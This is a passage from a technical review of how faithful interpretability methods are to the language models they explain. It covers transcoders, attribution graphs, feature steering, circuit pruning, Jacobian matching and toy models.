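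Swapping number features allows a more exact prediction. Haiku was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number, and it predicted 1995. The lookup-table feature for adding 6 and 9 was active, as it is for 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, and the prediction changed to 1998, which has the expected final digit because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The inhibition experiments on addition had not given such a clear result.

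### Planting a rhyme

Another experiment tested whether Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph traced that word back to "rabbit" features active on the line break, before the model had begun the second line.

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and for a rival rhyme, "habit", and injected a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this at successive tokens, one at a time, and the final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. This is a valuable control because the "green" feature also responds to the word "green" in many ordinary contexts. If the injection had worked only by activating the general concept of green, it should have had some effect at other positions too.

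They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, and it usually wrote a line that led up to it. After a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The 70% figure may be slightly too high, since one printed example counted as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare".

The line about the verdant meadow does not rhyme with "light", although a plan of this kind is supposed to produce a rhyme. The injection therefore tests how a planned word shapes a line but bypasses the model's choice of that word. The 70% success rate also doesn't measure how often the model plans its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the rest or the model sometimes improvises, and injecting a plan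 can't show which.

### Stronger than the feature normally gets

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that when they add a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often set it well above its typical activation. Lindsey and colleagues give figures for one case, in which Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" with "large" or "big", or the equivalent in French or Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for opposites and injected features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym in the right language, but the published intervention set the synonym features to six times their activation on the English prompt. The output switched in all three languages at about four times their activation on that prompt.

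Ameisen and colleagues attribute both this and their use of negative values in inhibition experiments to the intervention capturing only part of the mechanism. A supernode, for instance, may contain only some of the features that share a role. Suppose 24 features with equal effects normally represent "synonym", and a researcher has found four of them. Setting the known features to six times their usual strength would restore the full effect.

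But the same result could arise if the features normally do little and a large enough push along their directions happens to affect something that matters. Finding more of the supernode's missing features would help decide between these explanations. If their absence was the problem, injecting them as well should lower the strength needed. The similar switching point in three languages suggests a shared mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism works this way at ordinary strengths. The synonym experiment doesn't meet the standard set out earlier, which was gain of function within the natural range. In MT, by contrast, the weak current was enough to produce the bias, which the strong current abolished.

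In a preliminary Anthropic note, *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether it can change behaviour. A correctly labelled feature may therefore fail an injection test because those connections are weak.

Some models also resist steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used sparse-autoencoder features to push models off their task. Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, sometimes interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering continued. It did this at a rate of 3.8%, and smaller models did it less often. An injection that seems to fail over a long passage may therefore have worked at first. The experiment on capitals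 largely avoids this problem because it measures only the next word or so.

### Leaving only the circuit

To test sufficiency in the other sense, a researcher removes everything outside the proposed circuit and checks whether the model can still do the task. Let $x_i$ be the activity of node $i$, $\mu_i$ a fixed replacement value, and $m_i$ a switch that is 1 for nodes in the circuit and 0 for all others. Each node then passes on

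$$\tilde{x}_i = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\mu_i.$$

The circuit's nodes recompute their activity from the inputs they receive in the altered network, so $x_i$ may differ from its value in the intact model. Reversing the switches removes the circuit and keeps the rest, which tests necessity.

The result depends on the replacement value. Setting nodes to zero may give them values they never take on ordinary text, while using their average keeps any constant background they supply. A stricter method, causal scrubbing, replaces a node's activity with its activity on other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the proposed explanation is correct. Ameisen and colleagues cite research showing that circuit scores can change greatly with seemingly minor details of the ablation.

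Ameisen and colleagues did not score their supernode diagrams because the diagrams omit "boring" but necessary parts. For example, the diagram of 36 + 59 leaves out features that mark the prompt as a maths problem, so it would probably fail if run alone, even if everything drawn in it were correct.

This is a fair reason for not running the simplest version of the test, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether a diagram also omits something interesting. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing families of prompts and setting aside the features active on all of them. For addition, a researcher could leave those shared features running, remove everything else outside the diagram, and check whether the model still adds correctly.

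### Networks built to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI worried that circuits built from learned features partly reflect the choice of features rather than the model. So in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, and the circuits consist of the model's own parts, without a transcoder.

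Gao and colleagues tested the models, which were trained on Python code, on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For every task, they trained an on–off switch for each node to reach a target loss of 0.15 with as few nodes on as possible. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Switching a node off fixed it at its average value. For a given target loss, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models of similar ability. The circuits met the target on their own, and removing only their nodes severely damaged performance, so Gao and colleagues call them both necessary and sufficient.

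One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether the model closes quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the position where the model predicts the closing mark.

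The best evidence for the method comes from a circuit for closing nested lists, and it does not depend on isolating the circuit. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If the whole model works that way, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. The intact model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Placing unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list could also cause the opposite mistake.

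Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect to build leading models this way. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. But a sparse model used this way is another replacement model, and it is again an open question whether it matches the dense one.

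### Sufficient circuits that the model does not use

A 2026 replication by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme tested the pruning method on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. The circuits looked interpretable, but four results suggested that they could misrepresent the models they came from.

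The replicator tested pruning on a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the ordinary version, the model must continue a phrase about Leo with "he" or one about Rita with "she". The nonsense version instead required "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate on this version. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes, so the nonsense circuit was harder to find, but pruning still produced a small one.

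Deleting nodes can create behaviour as well as reveal it. Suppose one part of a network raises the score for "is" after male names by 4, and another part lowers it by 4. The intact network has no preference for "is", but pruning the second part creates one. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search for low error can find many such combinations. The replicator cites earlier work in which similar searches found subnetworks that did well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights.

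Another circuit lacked an important step. In the intact model, an attention head attends from the last word to the person's name. In the pruned model, that head spread its attention evenly over all the words, and the circuit worked only because it kept nodes that were nearly inactive on everything except names. The circuit diagram therefore doesn't show that the original model uses attention to pick out the name.

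Pruning could also change a node's role. One node had negative activity on female names in the pruned model but positive activity on male names in the intact one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning, so a label that was correct for the circuit would have been wrong for the intact model.

The most telling result was that many of the pruned circuits failed on new inputs. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name. Every prompt used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second. These rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The intact model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. The replicator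 ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target error. Many of those 77 found a circuit that used the second rule and failed almost completely on same-gender prompts.

Normalization can also make a pruned circuit score well when most of the mechanism is missing. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer and the rest of the network adds 30 in an unrelated direction. After the model divides by the total length, the score for the answer is $10/\sqrt{10^2+30^2}$, or 0.32. If pruning leaves one of the ten nodes and only 1 unit of the unrelated activity, the score rises to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, so a tenth of the mechanism appears more than sufficient. When the replicator held the divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better to same-gender prompts in one model but worse in another,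 so this correction did not solve the problem.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that replacing nodes with their averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. The replication is also an imperfect test of their work, because it set removed nodes to zero instead. The replicator chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, a task as simple as matching "he" or "she" to a name would have needed a circuit of around 100 nodes.

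The criticism applies to the pruning, so sparse training may still be useful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of dense models. A better pruning method might remove random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to make the circuit fail. This would expose a circuit that works only when one particular set of nodes is missing.

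Attribution graphs are probably less vulnerable to this problem, as the replicator also expects. Their pruning keeps nodes based on their calculated influence and does not search for whichever combination gives the right answer. The replication did not test attribution graphs, but the same-gender prompts suggest a way to do so. Someone could draw a graph on one set of prompts, use it to predict answers on prompts where two possible rules disagree, and check those predictions against the intact model.

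## Disturbing both models in the same way and comparing the responses

In the experiments so far, a researcher picks a feature or path from a graph, disturbs the original model there, and checks whether the result matches the graph, so the evidence covers only the paths someone chose to test. A broader test applies the same disturbance to both the original model and the local replacement model and checks whether their activity changes in the same way at every later layer, including effects the graph doesn't show.

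Comparing outputs alone can't establish that two models work in the same way, as the two accounts of addition showed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likens the replacement model to a model organism, a species that biologists study in place of another, and raises the same objection to judging it by its outputs. Georg Lange, in an online discussion of CLTs, imagines two models that can multiply any numbers, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would always give the same answers, but disturbing their intermediate results would tell them apart. For 23 × 14, adding 1 to the first model's running total gives 323 instead of 322. The second model adds 92 (23 × 4) to 23 tens, so adding 1 to the number of tens gives 332.

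Those two models have no intermediate result in common, so it is unclear what would count as the same disturbance in both. A replacement model, however, keeps the original network's residual stream, so a researcher can add the same vector to both models at the same layer and token position.

### Following a disturbance through the layers

Ameisen and colleagues ran this comparison on their 18-layer model. They fixed the attention patterns in both models and kept the replacement's error terms constant, so the two agreed exactly until the disturbance. They disturbed one token position at a time, in one of three ways: adding a random vector to the residual stream, adding a feature's encoder vector, or changing the activity of a feature in an earlier layer. Previously inactive features could switch on in response.

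Let $\delta_o^{\ell}$ be the change in the original's activity at layer $\ell$, meaning the disturbed activity minus the undisturbed, and $\delta_r^{\ell}$ the same for the replacement. Two scores compare them:

$$\cos = \frac{\delta_o^{\ell}\cdot\delta_r^{\ell}}{\|\delta_o^{\ell}\|\,\|\delta_r^{\ell}\|}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{\|\delta_o^{\ell}-\delta_r^{\ell}\|^2}{\|\delta_o^{\ell}\|^2}.$$

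The cosine is 1 if the changes point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated, regardless of size. The error also counts differences in size, and a replacement that did not change at all would have an error of 1.

This test is stricter than the ablation tests described earlier. Constrained patching holds the MLPs in the chosen range fixed, so some of the predicted effects are bound to appear, but here the original MLPs can respond from the start. The correlation of 0.72 from the earlier tests also measured only how well the ranks agreed, without regard to sign. In this test, a response that is three times too large raises the error, and one with the wrong sign also makes the cosine negative.

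One layer after the disturbance, the cosine was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. For other starting layers and kinds of disturbance, the cosine was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If $\rho$ is the length of the replacement's change divided by the length of the original's, the error equals $1+\rho^2-2\rho\cos$. The error is 0.4 when the cosine is 0.8 and the lengths are equal, so the reported figures are consistent with the replacement getting the size of the first response about right and its direction somewhat wrong.

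The two models' responses then diverged. Their agreement in direction declined gradually from layer to layer, but Ameisen and colleagues call the effect on magnitude potentially "catastrophically detrimental". For example, if the cosine similarity has fallen to 0.5 and the replacement's change is three times as long as the original's, the normalized squared error is 7, whereas predicting no change would give an error of 1.

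They suspect the cause is normalization, which the local replacement model freezes. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a disturbance adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The original model divides by the new length, 14.1, so the next block receives the added signal at a strength of 0.71. The replacement still divides by 10 and passes the signal on at a strength of 1. If later layers amplify the signal, the excess grows with each layer.

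The one-layer scores need a baseline before we can call them good. If the comparison includes the residual stream, both models carry the injected vector forward unchanged, which guarantees some agreement. Suppose that vector has length 1, the original's next layer responds by adding a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to it, and the replacement adds a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to both. The replacement's response is entirely wrong, but the cosine is 0.8 and the error is 0.4. These match the published figures only because of the lengths chosen here. A replacement whose MLPs did not react at all would score even better, at 0.89 and 0.2, and would be a useful baseline.

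As Ameisen and colleagues added features to the dictionary, the cosine stayed roughly constant, with signs of a slight decline, and the errors in magnitude grew. Yet larger dictionaries had improved reconstruction, agreement on the next token and the scores computed from graphs. A researcher who used those measures to choose a transcoder would pick the largest, which was, if anything, the least faithful under disturbance.

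Per-layer transcoders had cosines broadly similar to the CLTs'. Their error was lower one layer after the disturbance, but in the largest transcoders it accumulated slightly faster over the following layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs benefit from their shorter paths, which give errors fewer steps to build up. These results give little support to the worry that a CLT's different causal structure would make it much less faithful, though neither design did well over long distances.

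### How close is close enough

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, require a faithful explanation to predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance, and they require the intervention to put the model in a state that its training covered. A random vector may fail the second condition by pushing the stream in a direction that ordinary text hardly uses, where we learn little about normal operation from either model's response. The drawback of encoder vectors is that the replacement is most sensitive to those directions. Ameisen and colleagues regard disturbing an earlier feature as the most natural of their three methods and base their main results on it.

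They did not set a tolerance, so a cosine of 0.8 is neither a pass nor a failure. The theory of causal abstraction, which Goodman, Potts, Icard and colleagues offer as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. The degree of faithfulness needed depends on the claim. A cosine of 0.6 might support the claim that one group of features excites another, but it would not support a prediction of how strongly a particular feature will respond ten layers later.

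This may be why individual case studies, such as swapping Texas for California, succeed so often. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the layer-by-layer results seem at odds with those successes and suspect several factors. One is probably that the case studies are coarse. They usually disturb whole supernodes, check only the direction of the effects and use the most effective range of layers.

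Grouping features could by itself raise the cosine a lot. Suppose six features have the same true effect, and the replacement's errors for them are equal in size but unrelated. If the cosine for each feature is 0.6, disturbing all six together gives a cosine of about 0.88, because the true effects add up while the errors partly cancel. Supernodes would then be more trustworthy than their members. But features from the same transcoder may well share errors, in which case grouping would help less.

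### The Jacobian of a single layer

After several layers, a mismatch mixes the errors of all of them. Comparing Jacobians isolates one layer. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, $y_1 = x_1x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1+x_2$, and that a transcoder computes $\hat{y}_1 = 2x_1$ and $\hat{y}_2 = x_1+x_2$. For the input (3, 2), both give (6, 5). Their Jacobians at that input are

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{J} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

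Each row belongs to an output and each column to an input. The 3 in the top right means a small rise in $x_2$ raises the original's first output by three times as much, while the 0 means the same rise leaves the transcoder's first output unchanged. Raising $x_2$ from 2 to 2.1 gives a first output of 6.3 in the original and 6 in the transcoder.

Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, each read as one long list of numbers:

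$$\frac{\sum_{ij} J_{ij}\hat{J}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} J_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\hat{J}_{ij}^2}} = \frac{4+0+1+1}{\sqrt{15}\,\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.63.$$

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found an alignment of about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, and other layers behaved similarly. This means that the transcoder's Jacobian, after the best possible rescaling, could account for about 9% (0.3 squared) of the MLP's Jacobian, measured by squared size.

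This figure looks much worse than Ameisen and colleagues' 0.8, but the two are hard to compare. They come from different models and transcoders. The Jacobian of an MLP also leaves out the residual stream, so comparing Jacobians doesn't count a vector that both models carry forward as agreement. The comparison weights every input direction equally, whereas disturbing an earlier feature pushes the stream in a direction that the model presumably uses.

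A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features, and each term is the product of a feature's decoder and encoder vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski could therefore compute the alignment for any group of features. They called a feature a copy of a neuron if both of its vectors had a cosine similarity above a threshold, typically 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron. As noted earlier, the alignment was 0.3 for the copies alone and 0.05 for all the other features together. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, which requires no training, did as well as the full transcoder or better.

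In these transcoders, features that imitate parts of the original account for nearly all the similarity in how the two models respond to small disturbances. The other features help reproduce the layer's output, but they respond to changes in its input quite differently from the layer.

A perfect Jacobian match may not be desirable. The transcoder's Jacobian has at most as many independent directions as there are active features, perhaps 50 or 100, while an MLP's can have thousands. Matching it perfectly would therefore require thousands of active features, making the resulting graph unreadable. Some of the original's slopes may also be irrelevant to what it does. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar problem within transcoders, where features that are never active together can still have strong connections, which they call interference. If the original has such connections, copying them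 would clutter the graph without improving the explanation.

This objection explains why the score is below 1, but not why it is only 0.05. The most active neurons are also few, and they did at least as well as the transcoder under a similar restriction. Matching Jacobians during training is one proposed remedy for unfaithful transcoders.

Slopes also describe only very small changes. Madsen and colleagues note that gradient-based explanations are useful for larger interventions only if the model is roughly linear over that range. A feature with a threshold of 0.8 and an input of 0.7 has a slope of zero, although a modest increase in the input would switch it on. Shabalin and Piotrowski list this as a limitation, since they measured slopes and did not test how the models respond to interventions of ordinary size.

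### Copies of neurons and the features that training keeps finding

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders at five dictionary sizes and found that two with a million features each shared only about 22,000. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had one whose encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

| Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Recurring features that copy a neuron | Copies as a share of recurring features |
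|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

At every dictionary size, about nine in ten copies of single neurons recurred in the other run. Among the other features, the proportion fell from roughly 9% in the smallest dictionary to about 1% in the largest. The number that recurred still rose from 2,200 to 11,500, so wider transcoders find some reproducible structure beyond single neurons. They also learn hundreds of thousands of features that the other run did not find. The threshold of 0.7 may exaggerate the difference, because a feature that reappears slightly rotated, or split in two, counts as missing.

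The features that don't copy neurons may depend heavily on their random starting directions. In one type of transcoder, their encoders still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to those directions at the end of training, whereas unrelated directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to zero. The encoders of the features that copied neurons had turned about 90 degrees from where they started. In a transcoder of another type, most of the features still in use had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they copied neurons, so the result depends on the training method.

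Initializing the encoders at the directions of neurons raised the share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron's from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Two very different sets of features can therefore imitate one MLP equally well, as measured by training loss, but graphs drawn from them would show different units.

Copies also passed a test with large disturbances. Earlier research had traced addition in the open model Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching these neurons in three public transcoders, and removing the features' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features wrote to the same part of the stream, but none had a strong effect. Copies are still inexact, and in Gemma 3 4B they typically fired about a third as often as the neurons they matched.

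Not every other feature is an artefact, however. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons were active, each with several meanings, and transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a cleaner signal for the colour. The network might use such a combination as a unit, or the combination might exist only in the transcoder. To find out, a researcher would have to disturb the combination in the original network and compare the effect with that of disturbing each neuron separately.

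There is less evidence on CLTs. In two public ones, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. Shabalin and Piotrowski tentatively take this as a sign that the connections across layers do not reflect the original model's computation, but a feature that correctly summarized work spread over several layers would not resemble a single neuron either. Disturbing such a feature in both the replacement and the original and comparing their responses would be more informative than comparing weights.

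### Swapping layers between the two models

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, test a replacement by passing activity back and forth between it and the original. They study reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and ask what changed in the MLPs when a base model received this extra training. Instead of imitating a whole MLP, a transcoder adapter runs beside the base model's MLP and learns only the difference:

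$$\hat{h}_{\ell} = \hat{h}'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{base}(\hat{h}'_{\ell}) + T(\hat{h}'_{\ell}).$$

Here $\hat{h}'_{\ell}$ is the replacement's stream after attention, which comes from the reasoning model, and $T$ is the adapter. Since most of the computation stays in the base MLP, the adapters need only 0.1 to 10 active features per token on average. With 10, the replacement for a 7-billion-parameter model disagreed with the original on the most likely next token 9.2% of the time, compared with 28.5% without any adapter.

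Earlier results showed that a good match on the final token can hide errors that cancel. Suppose the first layer of a replacement makes a value too high by 2 and the second layer subtracts the 2. The output is correct, but neither layer does what its counterpart in the original does. Connecting the replacement's first layer to the original's second layer reveals the error, because the original's second layer does not subtract the extra 2.

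The training of the adapters includes a penalty for this, called a bridging loss, which Gao and colleagues had devised to link sparse and dense transformers. At every layer, the researchers take the replacement's stream and run it through the remaining layers of the original. The penalty is the divergence of the result from the original's own output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{r\to t} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{KL}\!\left(y_{target}\,\|\,M^{L}\circ\cdots\circ M^{\ell+1}(\hat{h}_{\ell})\right),$$

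where $M^{\ell}$ is the original's layer $\ell$ and $y_{target}$ its output. A second penalty feeds the original's stream into the remaining layers of the replacement. With $L$ layers there are $2^L$ ways to mix the two models, and the bridging loss covers only those that switch once. It changes what counts as success in training, because each layer now has to produce activity that the original's later layers can use, and each has to work on activity that the original produced.

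To measure internal faithfulness, Hu, Ward and colleagues compared the streams directly and then replaced only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single layer. The output always diverged less than when they replaced every layer, and the divergence shrank steadily as they replaced fewer. If later adapter layers had been correcting earlier ones, replacing only some layers should sometimes have made the output worse. So the layers seem to work independently. The bridging loss may partly explain this result, because it trained the model on the same kind of swap that the test uses.

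Each swap is, in a sense, a disturbance equal to the adapter's error, so it is small and close to ordinary activity. The swaps show that the original behaves much the same with the replacement's activity as with its own, but not that the two would respond alike to a larger disturbance. They also don't explain the base model's MLPs, which do most of the computation.

For one behaviour, however, the researchers did intervene on both models. They traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, some 2.5% of the total. Removing these features from the adapter shortened the replacement's answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the reasoning model itself also shortened its answers, but reduced its accuracy slightly. The shorter answers in both models are good evidence about what the features do as a group. They are weaker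 evidence that the features produce hesitation by the steps in the graph, because many features that promote "wait" would shorten answers in both models if removed.

### A simulated fly brain

Neuroscientists have tested a whole-brain simulation in a comparable way. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulates a fruit fly's brain from its connectome, a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines whether the connection is excitatory or inhibitory.

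Shiu and colleagues switched on the simulated neurons that sense sugar or water and noted which others became active. The simulation correctly predicted neurons that respond to these tastes in real flies, and neurons that flies need to start feeding. They then activated simulated neurons in the brain's feeding region, one type at a time, to see which would make the motor neurons fire. Optogenetic experiments on living flies supported the predictions.

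Researchers train a CLT to match the original network's activity, then infer the connections from the result. Shiu and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, taking the connections from an actual fly brain and using them to predict activity. They did not fit the simulation neuron by neuron to recordings, so its successes support the mapped connections as an explanation of the behaviour more strongly than a CLT's match to its training data supports the connections in a graph.

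The fly experiments were also an easier test than the layer-by-layer comparison of language models. They mostly tested which neurons respond and whether the fly extends its proboscis to feed, and a simulation can predict both correctly while getting the firing rates wrong. Its exact rates are unlikely to match anyway, because the simulated neurons are silent until they receive input, unlike many real ones. To score the simulation as Ameisen and colleagues scored their CLTs, researchers would have to record every neuron downstream of the disturbance and compare how much each one changed with the simulation's prediction.

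## Small networks whose mechanism is known in advance

Nobody has an independent account of how a language model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, so researchers can test an attribution graph only by its predictions. In a toy network, they choose the function and sometimes set every weight by hand. They can then train a transcoder on the network's activity, as they would for a language model, and compare the transcoder's features with the steps the network takes.

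A toy network can show that a replacement model can reconstruct every activation perfectly and still be wrong about the mechanism. It can also help identify which part of the training is responsible. It can't show how often such a failure occurs in large models.

### A feature the network does not have

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied a one-layer network that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. Two neurons per number are enough:

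$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For an input of 0.4, the first neuron outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 0. For an input of −0.4, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.4. Each neuron takes only one number as input. In the training inputs, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learns almost exactly the same neurons as the network.

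Olah then made one input recur, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. When $p$ made up 5% of the training inputs, the transcoder learned an additional feature that contributes

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(w\,p\cdot x - b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned constants. Olah calls it a datapoint feature, because it fires on $p$ and writes $p$. With $w = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, its activity on $p$ is 3 − 2 = 1, so it reproduces the output exactly. On an input with only two of the three ones, its activity is 2 − 2 = 0. The network itself has no unit for $p$ and handles it as three unrelated numbers.

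The sparsity penalty explains why the feature forms. On $p$, a transcoder that copies the network has three active features, while the datapoint feature can reproduce the output alone. If $p$ makes up a share $r$ of the inputs and each active feature adds a penalty of $\lambda$, the datapoint feature lowers the average penalty by $2r\lambda$. This reduction requires both a repeated input and a penalty on activity, which Olah identifies as the two necessary conditions. Across many combinations of repetition and penalty, their product controlled whether datapoint features formed, as expected from this expression.

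This saving requires the other features to stay inactive on $p$. Olah found that the features for the first three numbers had rotated until they no longer fired on $p$, which causes errors on other inputs. As an exaggerated example, suppose the feature for $x_1$ reads $x_1 - x_2 - x_3$ and the other two rotate likewise. The transcoder still gives the correct output for (1, 0, 0). But on (1, 1, 0) every feature is inactive, so it outputs zeros where the network outputs (1, 1, 0). If most numbers in the data are zero, such inputs are rare and the average reconstruction error hardly rises.

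To detect these features automatically, Olah compares what a feature $f$ writes on $p$, here called $y_f(p)$, with the contribution expected from a feature for a single number:

$$m(f,p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(y_f(p)\cdot\hat{p} - \max_{j\le 3}\, y_f(p)\cdot e_j\right).$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is $p$ rescaled to length 1, and $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. A feature that writes only the first number scores zero, because 0.58 − 1 is negative. The datapoint feature scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. Olah calls the measure crude, and it works only because the experimenter knows which input to look for.

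The kind of ablation used on language models would not expose the mistake. The first three entries of the network's output on $p$ are (1, 1, 1), and subtracting the datapoint feature's contribution changes them to (0, 0, 0). The feature would look necessary, although the network contains nothing like it. Subtracting any feature that accounts for an output will remove that output, whether or not the network computed it that way.

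### Penalizing the difference in slopes

Changing the input does expose the mistake. If the first number of $p$ falls from 1 to 0.8, the network's first three outputs become (0.8, 1, 1). The datapoint feature's activity falls to 0.8, so the transcoder gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). The Jacobians at $p$, restricted to those three numbers, show the same thing:

$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

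In the network each output depends only on its own input, and in the transcoder each depends on all three.

Olah argues that the Jacobian, taken over many inputs, is a good summary of how a single layer works. The weights are a poorer summary because reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not the computation. Neither change affects the Jacobian, which also reflects which neurons are active together.

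This suggests adding a penalty to the transcoder's training, $\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared differences between entries. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. A real MLP's matrices are so large that computing them for every input would take an enormous amount of compute. Olah instead multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and compares the results, $\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}}v - J_{\mathrm{TC}}v\|^2$, which takes little compute and gives the same answer on average, up to a constant factor. If the entries of $v$ are +1 or −1 at random, the result is 12 for a quarter of the draws and 4 for the rest, which averages to 6.

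Adding the penalty, which Olah calls Jacobian matching, removed the datapoint feature almost completely. The features for the three numbers in $p$ remained slightly rotated.

A transcoder can also reduce the penalty without adopting the right mechanism. Olah observed features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have steep slopes. For example, a feature that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x - 9.99)$ has an activity of only 0.01 at $x = 1$ but a slope of 10. If the sparsity penalty is proportional to activity, this feature adds almost nothing to it, and training can use the feature's slope to cancel differences between the Jacobians. The tanh penalty helps because it comes closer to counting active features. Olah also suggests penalizing the size of each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the product of the lengths of its input and output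 vectors. In this example, the product is 10 if the output vector has length 1.

Olah would not want a perfect match in a language model, because superposition adds slopes that don't matter. Suppose a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When the feature is active, the Jacobian should have one strong direction for it and nine weak ones for those other things, which are irrelevant to the current input. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that imitating the most active neurons would bring Gemma 3's transcoders most of the way to the best match possible with their number of active features.

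Another limit of Jacobian matching is that Olah tested it on one layer. Olah expects per-layer transcoders to stay fairly close to the original anyway, since they must predict the true activity at every layer using only one nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that must agree on memory contents after each operation are probably the same program. A cross-layer transcoder also has to match every layer's output, but it can compute that output from activity many layers earlier.

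### A second layer with nothing to do

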